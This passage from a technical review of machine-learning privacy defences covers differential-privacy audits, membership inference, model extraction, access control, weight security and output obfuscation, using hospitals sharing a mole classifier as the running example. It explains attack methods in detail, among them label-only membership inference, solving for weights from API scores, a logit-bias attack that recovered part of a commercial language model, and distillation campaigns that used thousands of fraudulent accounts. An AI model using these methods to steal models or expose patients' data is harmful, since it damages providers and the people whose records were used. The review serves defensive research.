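The result is the empirical ε. If it is clearly higher than the ε the developer claimed, the code or the proof contains an error. Audits have found several such errors. If it is lower, either the model leaks less than the proof allows or the attack was too weak.

The number of models limits what an audit can show. Suppose a tester trains 100 models with the canary and 100 without it, and correctly guesses which is which every time. At 95% confidence, each error rate could still be as high as 3.6%, so the audit shows only that ε is at least 3.3. To show that ε is at least 10, the tester would need about 81,000 models of each kind, even with a perfect attack.

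Testers therefore often assume that the attacker's error rates follow the normal-distribution formula above. Under that assumption, the same perfect score on 200 models implies an ε of about 21. Modi and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail when training uses random batches or when the attacker does not see the intermediate models, which are the conditions where most people would want to use it. They also criticise a second shortcut, picking the threshold that works best on the same models used to measure the result.

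These shortcuts make a large difference. Modi and colleagues trained 1,000 small models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a proven ε of 10. When they audited the models with both shortcuts, they measured an ε of 4.0. They measured only 0.9 when they chose the threshold on half of the models, tested it on the other half and dropped the normal-distribution assumption. They say the best-known audits of recent years also used both shortcuts. The results of those audits are best read as estimates, not as certified minimums.

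### What the auditor sees and what the auditor plants

Researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently for audits, so Modi and colleagues classify audits by the auditor's access to training and the kind of canary used. In a full-state audit, the auditor sees the intermediate models, while in a hidden-state audit they see only the finished one. An input-space canary is an actual record, such as an image, and training determines its gradient. A gradient-space canary is a gradient that the auditor inserts directly, without using a record.

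The first audit to reach the proven limit was by Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021). *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) reports that their attacker controlled the dataset, the order of the batches and all the training settings, and saw every intermediate model. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) came close to the limit with ordinary datasets and only two training runs, but the attacker still needed to see every update. These audits show that the standard analysis of DP-SGD is nearly exact for the attacker it describes, so a much smaller ε can only be proved by assuming a weaker attacker.

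Cebere and colleagues hid the intermediate models from the attacker but let the attacker insert gradients, which it had to choose before training began. When they inserted a gradient of the maximum size at every step, always affecting the same weight, the measured ε matched the proven one. Hiding the intermediate models therefore gave no protection, as the simplified calculation predicts. When they inserted the gradient at only some steps, the measured ε was lower than the proven one.

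Cebere and colleagues then strengthened the attacker again by letting it choose how the model's error responds to its weights, so that later training steps would preserve the inserted signal. This closed the gap when batches were large relative to the noise, but a gap remained when they were small. They regard the remaining gap as strong evidence that hiding the intermediate models does protect some neural networks, though less than it protects convex models.

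Annamalai and De Cristofaro studied an attacker who could add a blank image to the training data and measure the finished model's error on it. Measuring that error requires only the scores that the hospitals' interface returns. The attacker could not see intermediate models or control gradients, but they let the attacker choose the starting weights, because DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights.

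| Audit | Training state | Canary | Proven ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr, Song and colleagues | Full | Gradient, with a dataset built for the attack | Various | Equal to the proven ε |
| Nasr, Hayes and colleagues | Full | Gradient | Various | Nearly equal |
| Nasr, Hayes and colleagues | Hidden | Input | 8 | About 1.6 on CIFAR-10 |
| Cebere and colleagues | Hidden | Gradient at every step | Various | Equal to the proven ε |
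| Cebere and colleagues | Hidden | Gradient at some steps | Various | Lower, except in the case described above |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Hidden | Input, with chosen starting weights | 10 | 6.48 on MNIST, 4.96 on CIFAR-10 |
| Modi and colleagues | Hidden | Input | 10 | 0.47 to 2.93 on CIFAR-10, depending on the canary |

Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose starting weights that would increase leakage by first training the model without DP on similar images. The model then had little left to learn from the other records, so their gradients were small and the canary's stood out. On MNIST, five passes of this pre-training halved the average gradient and raised the measured ε from 3.41 to 6.48. The next table compares random and pre-trained starting weights. For its last column, the researchers took a larger network already trained on public images and trained only the final layer on the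 private CIFAR-10 images.

| Proven ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pre-trained | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pre-trained | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 9.33 |

The low figures in the first two rows are weak evidence of privacy, because the researchers trained only 200 models for each full-training audit. The estimates are also noisy. One run of the final-layer audit gave 1.37 for a proven ε of 1, which would suggest a bug if random variation could not explain it. The paper's introduction also gives 8.30 instead of 9.33 for what appears to be the same experiment.

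The final-layer result should worry the hospitals most. Fine-tuning a public model gives better accuracy for the same ε, so they may well prefer it to training from random weights. Training only the final layer is much simpler than training a whole network, and an attacker who sees only the finished model can then learn almost everything that the proof allows. Starting that layer from random weights hardly reduced the leakage, with a measured ε of 9.19. If the hospitals fine-tune this way, they should assume that the model leaks nearly as much as the proven ε allows.

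They should do the same if each hospital keeps its own photographs and they train the classifier together, because each hospital would normally receive the intermediate models. A dishonest hospital would then be in much the same position as a full-state auditor, although an ordinary patient's gradients would stand out less than a canary's.

If the hospitals instead train the whole network from random weights on one server, a gap between the proven ε and what an attack can achieve is more plausible, but its size is unclear. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used every record at every step, whereas most developers use random batches, and they leave open whether an input-space audit can reach the proven ε with random batches. Such questions are slow to answer because audits take so much computation. Auditing one small CIFAR-10 model took about 50 hours of GPU time, and a developer could hardly train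 hundreds of copies of a large language model. Some audits need only one training run because they insert many canaries at once, but so far they give low estimates. Modi and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10 models with a proven ε of 10 and measured only 0.20.

### Learning a diagnosis

The employer in the previous section knows that a patient's record was used and wants to learn the diagnosis. The diagnosis is less well protected than the usual add-or-remove ε suggests. Pradhan and colleagues confirmed this with audits that replaced one record with another. In their gradient-space version, the two records push the same weight by the maximum amount in opposite directions. Removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most R, but this replacement changes it by 2R. The noise stays the same, so μ doubles in the normal-distribution formula. At ε = 8 and a false-positive rate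 of 1%, the highest possible true-positive rate rises from 25% to 84%.

They also built canaries from real images, including one in which only the label changes. This is the employer's problem, since the label is the diagnosis. The audits found leaks greater than the add-or-remove ε permits, but never greater than the ε for replacing a record. DP-SGD was therefore working correctly, and the mistake was applying a guarantee about membership to a known patient's label or other attributes.

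### Reconstructing a record

Reconstructing a training photograph is much harder than detecting whether it was in the training data, because the attacker must choose among an enormous number of possible images rather than between two answers. DP therefore gives useful protection against reconstruction at values of ε that offer little against membership inference.

Suppose that an attacker knows every training record except one. Let κ be the attacker's chance of guessing the missing record well enough without seeing the model. If the hospitals had trained the model without that record, seeing the model would not improve this chance. By the definition of DP, including the record can raise the probability of success to at most

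e^ε · κ + δ.

If κ is one in a trillion, the first term is only about three in a billion even at ε = 8, and the limit is almost entirely δ. If the secret is a four-digit code, κ is one in ten thousand and the limit is about 30%. For a diagnosis that the attacker could guess correctly half the time, the formula gives no protection at ε = 8. κ also depends on what the attacker already knows and what counts as success, so it is much higher for an attacker who has a similar photograph of the same mole or needs only a rough likeness.

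Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied this kind of attacker. They gave the attacker the finished weights and all the training data except one image, and trained a second network to reconstruct the missing image from the weights. The attack succeeded against ordinary image classifiers, but DP could prevent it with little loss of accuracy. Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Accuracy in AI for Medical Imaging*, compared the theoretical risk with the success of actual attacks. They also found that DP could prevent reconstruction of medical images, even at a very large ε, with negligible loss of accuracy. They consider it negligent to train on sensitive data without any DP.

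That seems right as an argument for using some DP rather than none. It does not show that a very large ε is adequate for the hospitals, because their insurer already has the photograph and only wants to know whether it was in the training set.

### Can a developer rely on a large ε?

The best argument for relying on a large ε is that the alternatives protect privacy less well. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) compared DP-SGD with five defences that had no privacy proof but whose designers claimed a better balance of privacy and accuracy. They tuned DP-SGD to reach at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which required so little noise that the proven ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. DP-SGD still protected the most exposed records better than any of the five defences at similar accuracy. None of the defences' original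 evaluations had included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy.

A developer can also limit what attackers can do by computing all the gradients itself and keeping the intermediate models private, which Modi and colleagues point out is often possible. For the hospitals, an attack that requires inserted gradients may then be irrelevant, in which case they need not give up accuracy to stop it.

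However, a failed audit shows only that one attack failed. Modi and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 using the same method and the same proven ε of 10. They measured an ε of 0.47 when the canary was a mislabelled image, and 2.93 when it was an image built along the direction in which the training data varies least. A tester who had tried only mislabelled images would have greatly underestimated the leak, and a canary that nobody has thought of yet might reveal more. Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD specifically to lower the measured ε, but they accept that such a measurement is not a guarantee against all attacks.

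Tests can also mislead by averaging over the wrong records. Researchers usually evaluate a defence by attacking every record in a dataset and reporting the share that the attack identifies. Aerni and colleagues show what this can miss with a deliberately absurd defence, which announces whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Over a dataset D, any attack on it satisfies

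TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|,

where |D| is the number of records. With 50,000 records, the attack does at most 0.002 percentage points better than guessing, so the defence looks almost perfect. For the person it names, it provides no privacy whatsoever.

Real models also expose some people much more than others, so Aerni and colleagues measured the attack's success only on canaries that resembled the most vulnerable records, and adapted the attack to each defence. The five defences then leaked about ten times as much as the usual evaluation had suggested. Modi and colleagues later reproduced one of these results, for HAMP, a defence that disguises the model's confidence. An attack using only the predicted labels identified 28.5% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

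Modi and colleagues also found that models trained with DP-SGD expose some training examples more than others. They coloured handwritten digits so that a quarter of each class had an unusual colour, then planted a canary in either the common or the unusual group. The measured ε was 0.04 for the common group and 1.15 for the unusual one. If few of the hospitals' photographs show dark skin, an average over all patients may understate how easily an attacker can detect the patients in those photographs, but the proven ε limits the leak for every patient.

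A large ε is therefore reasonable as a practical measure against known attacks, provided that the hospitals audit the model with strong canaries and do not describe the proven ε as meaningful protection. A large ε is harder to justify when they cannot limit what attackers see. The gap between the measured and proven ε may depend on keeping the intermediate models secret, so someone who steals them could close it. The gap may also shrink as attacks improve. If a better attack appeared, the hospitals could withdraw a classifier from their own server, but they could not recall copies already taken from doctors' phones.

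## Access control over data, queries and weights

Access control can protect the classifier's commercial value, which differential privacy (DP) does not, and it doesn't make the diagnoses less accurate. But an attacker who bypasses it may gain everything it protects at once.

### Four points of control

A clinic that wants a diagnosis does not need the training photographs or a copy of the weights, and may not need a probability. The hospitals can therefore refuse or limit access at four points.

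| Point of control | What it can block | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Copying the photographs and diagnoses, or tampering with them | People with permission are trustworthy, and the model does not reveal the records |
| Stored weights | Exact copying of the model, and attacks that use gradients or unlimited offline queries | No attacker reaches a machine that holds the file, and the model's answers do not give it away |
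| Right to query | Any attack through the interface by someone without an account, and attacks by users that need many queries | Each account belongs to a different person, and attackers need more queries than honest users |
| Detail of each answer | Attacks that need scores | The predicted labels do not contain the same information |

Restricting access to the training photographs does not prevent membership inference, because the classifier's answers reveal some information about the photographs to people who cannot open the files. If the hospitals also deleted the clinics' photographs after each diagnosis, a thief would have less to steal.

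### Restricting queries

Authentication makes each clinic prove its identity, usually with a password or a secret key. It keeps out people without an account and lets the hospitals trace a suspicious query. A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. Query monitoring looks for patterns that suggest an attack, such as thousands of versions of one photograph that differ by a few pixels. The hospitals can also remove the probability scores, so that the interface returns only "melanoma" or "harmless".

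Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, say that defences against model extraction can detect or slow an attack but cannot prevent it. Every correct answer tells the user something about the classifier, and an interface whose answers contained no information would be useless to the clinics. How far these controls slow an attacker depends on how many answers the attacker needs, which researchers have measured for several kinds of interface since 2016.

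### Copying a model from its scores

In 2016, Amazon, BigML and other companies let customers upload data, train a model and query it over the internet. Most returned detailed scores. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could use the scores to solve for a simple model's weights.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability p:

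p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β))).

Rearranging this gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The attacker chooses the input x and sees p, so each query produces a linear equation in the unknown weights w and β. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to find them all. For a model with c classes, the attack uses c(d + 1) queries.

Tramèr and colleagues trained a model on Amazon's service to recognise handwritten digits, then recovered it by sending 650 queries through the ordinary interface. The attack took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

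If the service returns only labels, the attacker can train a copy on them and keep querying the inputs the copy is least certain about. In local experiments on similar models, this produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs, but took about 100 times more queries than the attack that uses scores. Copying the digit model took 65,000 queries. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, removing the scores would have raised the cost of the attack from $0.07 to $6.50.

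Deep networks are harder to copy this closely. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 label-only queries to copy networks with only about a thousand weights each, and the copies agreed with the originals on 99.2% of test inputs. At the same ratio of queries to weights, an image classifier with several million weights would take hundreds of millions of queries. But neither a rival firm nor a fraudster looking for adversarial examples needs such a close copy. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a surrogate that agreed with its target about 80% of the time was good enough to prepare attacks on the target.

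The interface's other features can matter as much as its scores. BigML sold access to decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its inputs. It accepted queries with some inputs left blank, a convenience for customers with incomplete data. By leaving inputs blank, an attacker could find out which input the tree tested next. This reduced the number of queries needed to copy one large tree from 101,057 to 29,609.

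### Membership inference from labels

Removing the confidence scores may not stop the insurer. The simplest membership inference attack relies on unusually high confidence, which an attacker can estimate from labels alone, as Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*.

The method is easiest to understand for logistic regression. The model changes its answer where w·x + β = 0, which researchers call the decision boundary. The distance from an input x to the boundary is

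|w·x + β| / ‖w‖ = |ln(p / (1 − p))| / ‖w‖.

An attacker who can measure the distance therefore learns the same thing as one who sees the score p. Deep networks have curved boundaries, but the distance still works as a rough substitute for confidence. To measure it, the attacker starts with an image that the model labels differently from the target photograph and gradually moves it towards the photograph, checking the label at each step to stay close to the boundary. A photograph unusually far from the boundary was probably in the training data.

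Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared this attack with one that used the scores and with a very simple one, the gap attack, which guesses "in" whenever the model labels a photograph correctly. If half of the tested photographs come from the training data, the gap attack is right with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses about models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on MNIST's handwritten digits. Random guessing would score 50%.

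| Attack | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | One label | 83.5 | 53.2 |
| Confidence attack | Scores | 88.1 | 55.7 |
| Boundary distance | Many labels | 88.0 | 57.8 |
| Boundary distance and shifted images | Many labels | 89.2 | 58.7 |

The label-only attacks did about as well as the one that used scores, or better. Defences that alter the scores but not the label did not stop the label-only attacks, because these attacks don't use the scores.

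These figures would exaggerate the risk to a well-trained classifier. By the formula, a gap attack that is right 83.5% of the time implies that the CIFAR-100 model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. If the hospitals' classifier had a gap of five points, the same attack would be right 52.5% of the time. The figures are also averages over all records, so they can hide how well an attacker does on the most exposed ones. *OSLO* (2024), which presents a one-query attack, notes that earlier label-only methods struggled to identify many members with few false alarms. However, the later attack on HAMP by Modi and colleagues did this from labels alone, so the difficulty is not inherent to label-only attacks.

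Measuring the distance well enough to match the confidence attack took about 2,500 queries per record, which would have cost about $0.25 at the commercial prices of the time. If the hospitals allowed 1,000 queries an hour, the insurer could test one applicant in two and a half hours.

Some attacks need far fewer queries. Developers often train image classifiers on shifted copies of each photograph so that the model recognises objects wherever they appear. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that training on images shifted by up to five pixels raised a model's accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7%. It also made the model leak more about its training images, because it became unusually reliable on shifted versions of them. To exploit this, an attacker submits a photograph and 20 shifted versions and counts how many the model classifies correctly. A query limit low enough to prevent this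 attack would also prevent an ordinary clinic from using the model normally.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues conclude that a defence has to reduce how much the model depends on its training records. In their tests, only DP and a strong penalty on large weights meaningfully reduced the leakage, and both made the models less accurate. When they tuned DP to keep accuracy comparable to an undefended model's, ε exceeded 100, so the formal guarantee was meaningless.

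### Recovering one layer of a commercial language model

By 2024 the most valuable models were language models far too large to copy exactly by solving equations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) still recovered the final layer of two commercial models from OpenAI and the width of three others.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. If g(p) stands for the h internal numbers that the model computes from a prompt p, the l logits are

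z = W·g(p).

W is the final layer, a table of weights with l rows and h columns. Models usually have many more tokens than internal numbers. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and between 4,096 and 8,192 internal numbers.

The attack exploits this difference. Every list of 32,000 logits is a combination of the same h columns, where h is the width of the model. Once an attacker has collected h independent lists, any further list is a combination of those already collected, so the attacker can find h by counting the independent lists. A standard matrix calculation on the same lists then recovers W·G, which is the final layer W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix G.

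OpenAI's interface did not return full lists of logits. It returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which is useful for steering the model's output. An attacker could add a large bias B to an unlikely token i and so push it into the top five. If yᵢ is the log-probability returned for that token, and y_R is the one returned in the same answer for a reference token R, the difference between their original logits is

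zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

The attacker repeats this for every token to reconstruct the whole list up to a constant. Carlini and colleagues carried out the attack with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they found.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
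| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

The researchers did not extract the final layers of the two gpt-3.5 models because they wanted to keep those weights secure. After they reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive.

Removing log-probabilities from the interface would not have stopped the attacks, because an attacker can still adjust the biases until a different token becomes the most likely one, and deduce the logits from the size of the change. The best version of this attack used 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the interface returned log-probabilities. Removing the bias feature, or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, would have blocked all the attacks in the study.

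This attack would fail against the hospitals' classifier because it has only two possible answers and certainly more than two internal numbers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer, and no immediate practical harm from an attacker recovering that layer. They left open whether such attacks are more dangerous than the older method of training a copy on the model's answers.

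### Why a limit per account fails

Many services limit each account's queries, but an attacker can open several accounts. Researchers call this a Sybil attack. If an attack takes Q queries and each account is allowed c of them, the attacker needs Q/c accounts. With a price of p per query and a cost of a for each new account, the total cost is

Q·p + (Q/c)·a.

Lowering c makes the attack more expensive only if a is substantial. Suppose the rival firm wants 100,000 answers and the hospitals allow each account 1,000 per month. The rival could finish in a month with 100 accounts. If opening an account takes only an email address, the limit adds almost nothing to the cost. If the hospitals require a signed contract with a licensed clinic, 100 accounts would be very hard to get. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the hospitals check identities.

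The hospitals could instead count similar queries across all accounts. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting biased queries about the same prompt in this way, but point out that the provider would have to pool records of every user's queries, which creates privacy risks. For the hospitals, those records would be photographs of patients. This might detect thousands of versions of one mole, but not a rival who sends photographs of 100,000 different lesions, since a busy group of clinics might do the same.

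In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbade these companies from distilling Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
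|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged roughly 670 exchanges each. A regular user could easily reach that number, so a cap low enough to prevent the campaigns would also have affected many honest customers. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies a higher average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

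Anthropic says the companies bought access to Claude from resellers because it does not sell access in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Removing scores would not have helped, because the companies wanted the text of the answers. Anthropic relied mainly on monitoring. It looked for large numbers of similar prompts about a narrow skill, and linked accounts through their timing, payment methods and internet addresses. In one case, Anthropic detected the campaign before the company had released the model it was training. But MiniMax still redirected nearly half of its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

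These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to support its long-standing call for restrictions on chip exports to China. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies had responded publicly when the article appeared. Anthropic does not say how much the answers improved the companies' models. Still, the account is good evidence that a large provider with strong reasons to stop distillation could not do so by limiting accounts. Anthropic has since strengthened identity checks for the types of account that attackers most often exploited, shared information with other providers, and begun developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation.

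### Protecting the stored weights

An attacker who steals the weight file does not need to query the interface. Szyller and Asokan mention breaking into a device or bribing an employee as ways to get the file. The attacker has an exact copy of the model, without the errors that come from training a surrogate.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND studied this threat for the most advanced language models. It focused on weights because almost all of the expense of building a model goes into producing them. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that someone with a stolen model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, with no restrictions or monitoring.

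RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. The experts judged how feasible each method would be for each class. From this, RAND defined five security levels and recommended measures for each level to stop a given class of attacker.

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, summarises three of the levels. Security level 1 (SL1) protects against amateurs, SL3 against criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 against a nation state that has made the model a priority target. SL2 and SL4 fall between these. The levels describe which attackers a system should be able to stop, and a system that is adequate against criminals may fail against a government.

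A security level is not a mathematical limit like ε. RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinions, and the experts sometimes disagreed significantly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to turn the highest level into detailed requirements, aims for systems that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers. This is much weaker than a proof, but it is probably the strongest claim anyone could honestly make about a data centre.

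In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States. Meanwhile, the speaker in *Security* says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, but expects companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

RAND suggests an interface that lets people run a model without copying it, since most people who work with a model do not need to read the whole file. This would suit the hospitals well, because engineers could still run the classifier but fewer people could steal it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also recommends encrypting the weights and restricting access to them once a model is in use.

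RAND's assumption that the model is large also does not apply to the hospitals. The largest language models take up terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice or interrupt. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours. Copying an image classifier of 100 megabytes would take eight seconds, and the file would fit on any memory stick. If the hospitals put the classifier on doctors' phones, anyone holding one of the phones would have the encrypted file, and its secrecy would depend on how well each phone protects the decryption key.

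Protecting the weights would not protect the knowledge needed to reproduce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to the methods that developers use to improve their models. Encryption and passwords do little to contain such a method, because someone can pass it on in a brief conversation. The paper recommends dividing the knowledge among employees so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels of security, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work. No group of hospitals would accept such measures for a mole classifier.

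RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports of a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

### An authorised user who misuses access

Suppose a doctor at a registered clinic agrees to help the insurer. The hospitals' authentication correctly lets the doctor in, and the rate limit of 1,000 queries an hour allows the 21-query attack on 47 applicants an hour. Monitoring might detect the shifted photographs, but doctors also have innocent reasons to send several pictures of one mole. Access control can slow the attack and may help the hospitals identify the doctor afterwards, but it probably cannot prevent the attack on its own.

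If each patient contributed one photograph, DP at ε = 1 would limit the doctor to identifying at most 2.7% of real patients at a false-positive rate of 1%, however many queries the doctor sent.

A dishonest engineer at one of the hospitals is harder to guard against, because whoever prepares the training photographs must be able to read them and can therefore copy them. Differential privacy does not protect the raw photographs, so the hospitals can only limit how many people have access and how many records each person can see, and keep logs that would expose a large download.

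### A stolen weight file

If someone steals the classifier's weights and sells them to the insurer, authentication, rate limits, monitoring and the removal of scores all fail together. These defences operate only on the hospitals' server, so designing each one carefully doesn't prevent this.

Testing 100,000 people with the boundary attack, at 2,500 queries each, would take more than 28 years through an interface limited to 1,000 queries an hour. With the file and a processor that classifies 1,000 photographs a second, it would take about three days. The insurer could also compute the scores from the file and use a simple confidence attack instead, which would take less than two minutes for all 100,000 people.

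With DP, the theft does not change the limit on what the insurer can learn about any one patient. That limit changes only when the hospitals use the patients' records again, by an amount they can calculate beforehand. The table compares these changes, again for a patient with one photograph and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| What happens | Restrictions on queries | Highest true-positive rate with DP (ε = 1) |
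|---|---|---|
| The insurer opens a second account | The insurer can send twice as many queries | 2.7% |
| The interface starts returning scores | Some attacks need far fewer queries | 2.7% |
| Someone steals the weights | No restriction remains | 2.7% |
| The hospitals retrain at ε = 1 on the same patients, and someone steals both versions | No restriction remains | 7.4% |
| Someone steals the training photographs | Irrelevant | No protection |

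The comparison would favour DP less at ε = 8, where the limit is already close to 100% before anyone steals anything. A programming error that left out the noise could also remove the whole guarantee.

The hospitals can strengthen access control after they discover an attack, whereas they cannot lower the ε of a classifier they have already released. They can close accounts, remove a feature from the interface or require better proof of identity, much as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did. But tighter access control affects only people who still use the hospitals' server.

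## Obfuscation of outputs, training data and models

Passwords and query limits stop protecting the classifier once it leaves the hospitals' server, but obfuscation remains part of the file. It also tends to reduce accuracy only slightly, which makes it tempting to anyone who finds the accuracy loss from differential privacy (DP) too large. However, an obfuscated object must still work for whoever receives it, and attackers have often recovered the secret from the steps that make it work.

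### What counts as obfuscation

An obfuscation method turns an object z, such as a list of scores, into an altered version O(z) that is harder to exploit but that the recipient can still use directly.

Encryption differs from obfuscation because nobody can use an encrypted file before decrypting it. Encryption's security depends on a key, and guessing a 128-bit key takes about 10³⁸ attempts on average, even for someone who knows every detail of the algorithm. Anyone who has an obfuscated model file can run it immediately, so the file and the app around it must already contain everything needed to run it.

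Unlike DP noise, obfuscation is usually supported only by evidence that particular attacks failed. It also differs from keeping a design secret, which leaves the model itself unchanged. If the hospitals withheld their classifier's architecture, an attacker who guessed it would face no further obstacle.

Some obfuscation methods are close to encryption. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature of MindSpore, a deep learning platform, that produces model files which compute the right answers only if the app supplies certain extra inputs. These inputs resemble a key, but the app has to contain them, so an attacker who takes the app apart will find them too.

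### Kerckhoffs's principle and the value of delay

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He reasoned that an army can change a key quickly but cannot easily replace a cipher that all its officers use. The hospitals would have the same problem replacing an obfuscation method installed on thousands of phones.

Under this principle, the attacker in a fair test of obfuscation knows the method but not the random choices made when applying it. For example, if a tool gives each layer of a network a random name, the attacker knows that the names are meaningless but not what kind of layer each one stands for.

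Many obfuscation methods fail such a test, but they may still delay an attacker. Suppose that it takes time B to build a tool that defeats the method and time r to run the tool on one model. Breaking n models then takes

B + n·r.

If B is a month and r is ten minutes, the first version of the classifier is safe for a month and each later version for ten minutes. Making new random choices for every release increases n, but this hardly matters when r is small. If someone publishes the tool, B falls to almost nothing for everyone else.

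A one-month delay is useful for a secret that loses its value quickly, such as the weights of a classifier the hospitals plan to replace soon. It is much less useful for a patient's diagnosis, which may remain sensitive for life.

### Altered scores

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) disguises a classifier's scores to defend against membership inference. Many such attacks train a second classifier to tell from a list of scores whether a record was in the training data. MemGuard turns the scores into adversarial examples that this second classifier misclassifies.

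The defender doesn't know which attack classifier it will face, so it trains one of its own, g, and relies on noise that fools g to fool others as well. For each list of scores s, it looks for noise n such that

g(s + n) ≈ 1/2,

which means that g can only guess. The altered scores must still be probabilities that add up to 1, and the most likely class must stay the same. The defender then adds the noise with a probability p, chosen so that the average change stays within a budget.

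Suppose the hospitals' classifier gives a photograph a 0.97 probability of melanoma and 0.03 of being harmless, and MemGuard finds that 0.80 and 0.20 would fool g. The two changes of 0.17 add up to 0.34. With a budget of 0.1, p can be at most 0.1/0.34, or 29%. The hospitals would have to make the random choice only once for each photograph and return the same version every time. Otherwise, an attacker could see both versions by submitting the photograph repeatedly.

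MemGuard needs no retraining and never changes a diagnosis. In tests on three datasets, it reduced the accuracy of score-based attacks more than earlier defences did when they distorted the scores by the same amount. Jia and colleagues also considered an adaptive attacker who trains the attack classifier to resist adversarial examples, but they assumed that this attacker would still use the scores.

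MemGuard cannot stop the label-only attacks described in the previous section, because it leaves every label unchanged. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call defences of this kind "confidence masking". They also defeated adversarial regularisation, which tries to remove the signal from the scores by changing how the model trains. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also found that altering scores does not stop label-only attacks. Its two attacks remained reasonably effective unless training included heavy regularisation, meaning strong measures against overfitting.

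MemGuard may still slow the insurer down, because label-only attacks can take thousands of queries per applicant. On a doctor's phone it would add very little protection, because the attacker could read the scores from memory before the app adds the noise.

### Encoded training data

The hospitals might want an outside company to train their classifier without seeing the photographs. One approach is to encode the photographs so that people cannot recognise them but a network can still learn from them. InstaHide, a method from 2020 that won a Bell Labs Prize, blends several images and then flips the signs of random pixels:

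x̃ = s ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₖxₖ).

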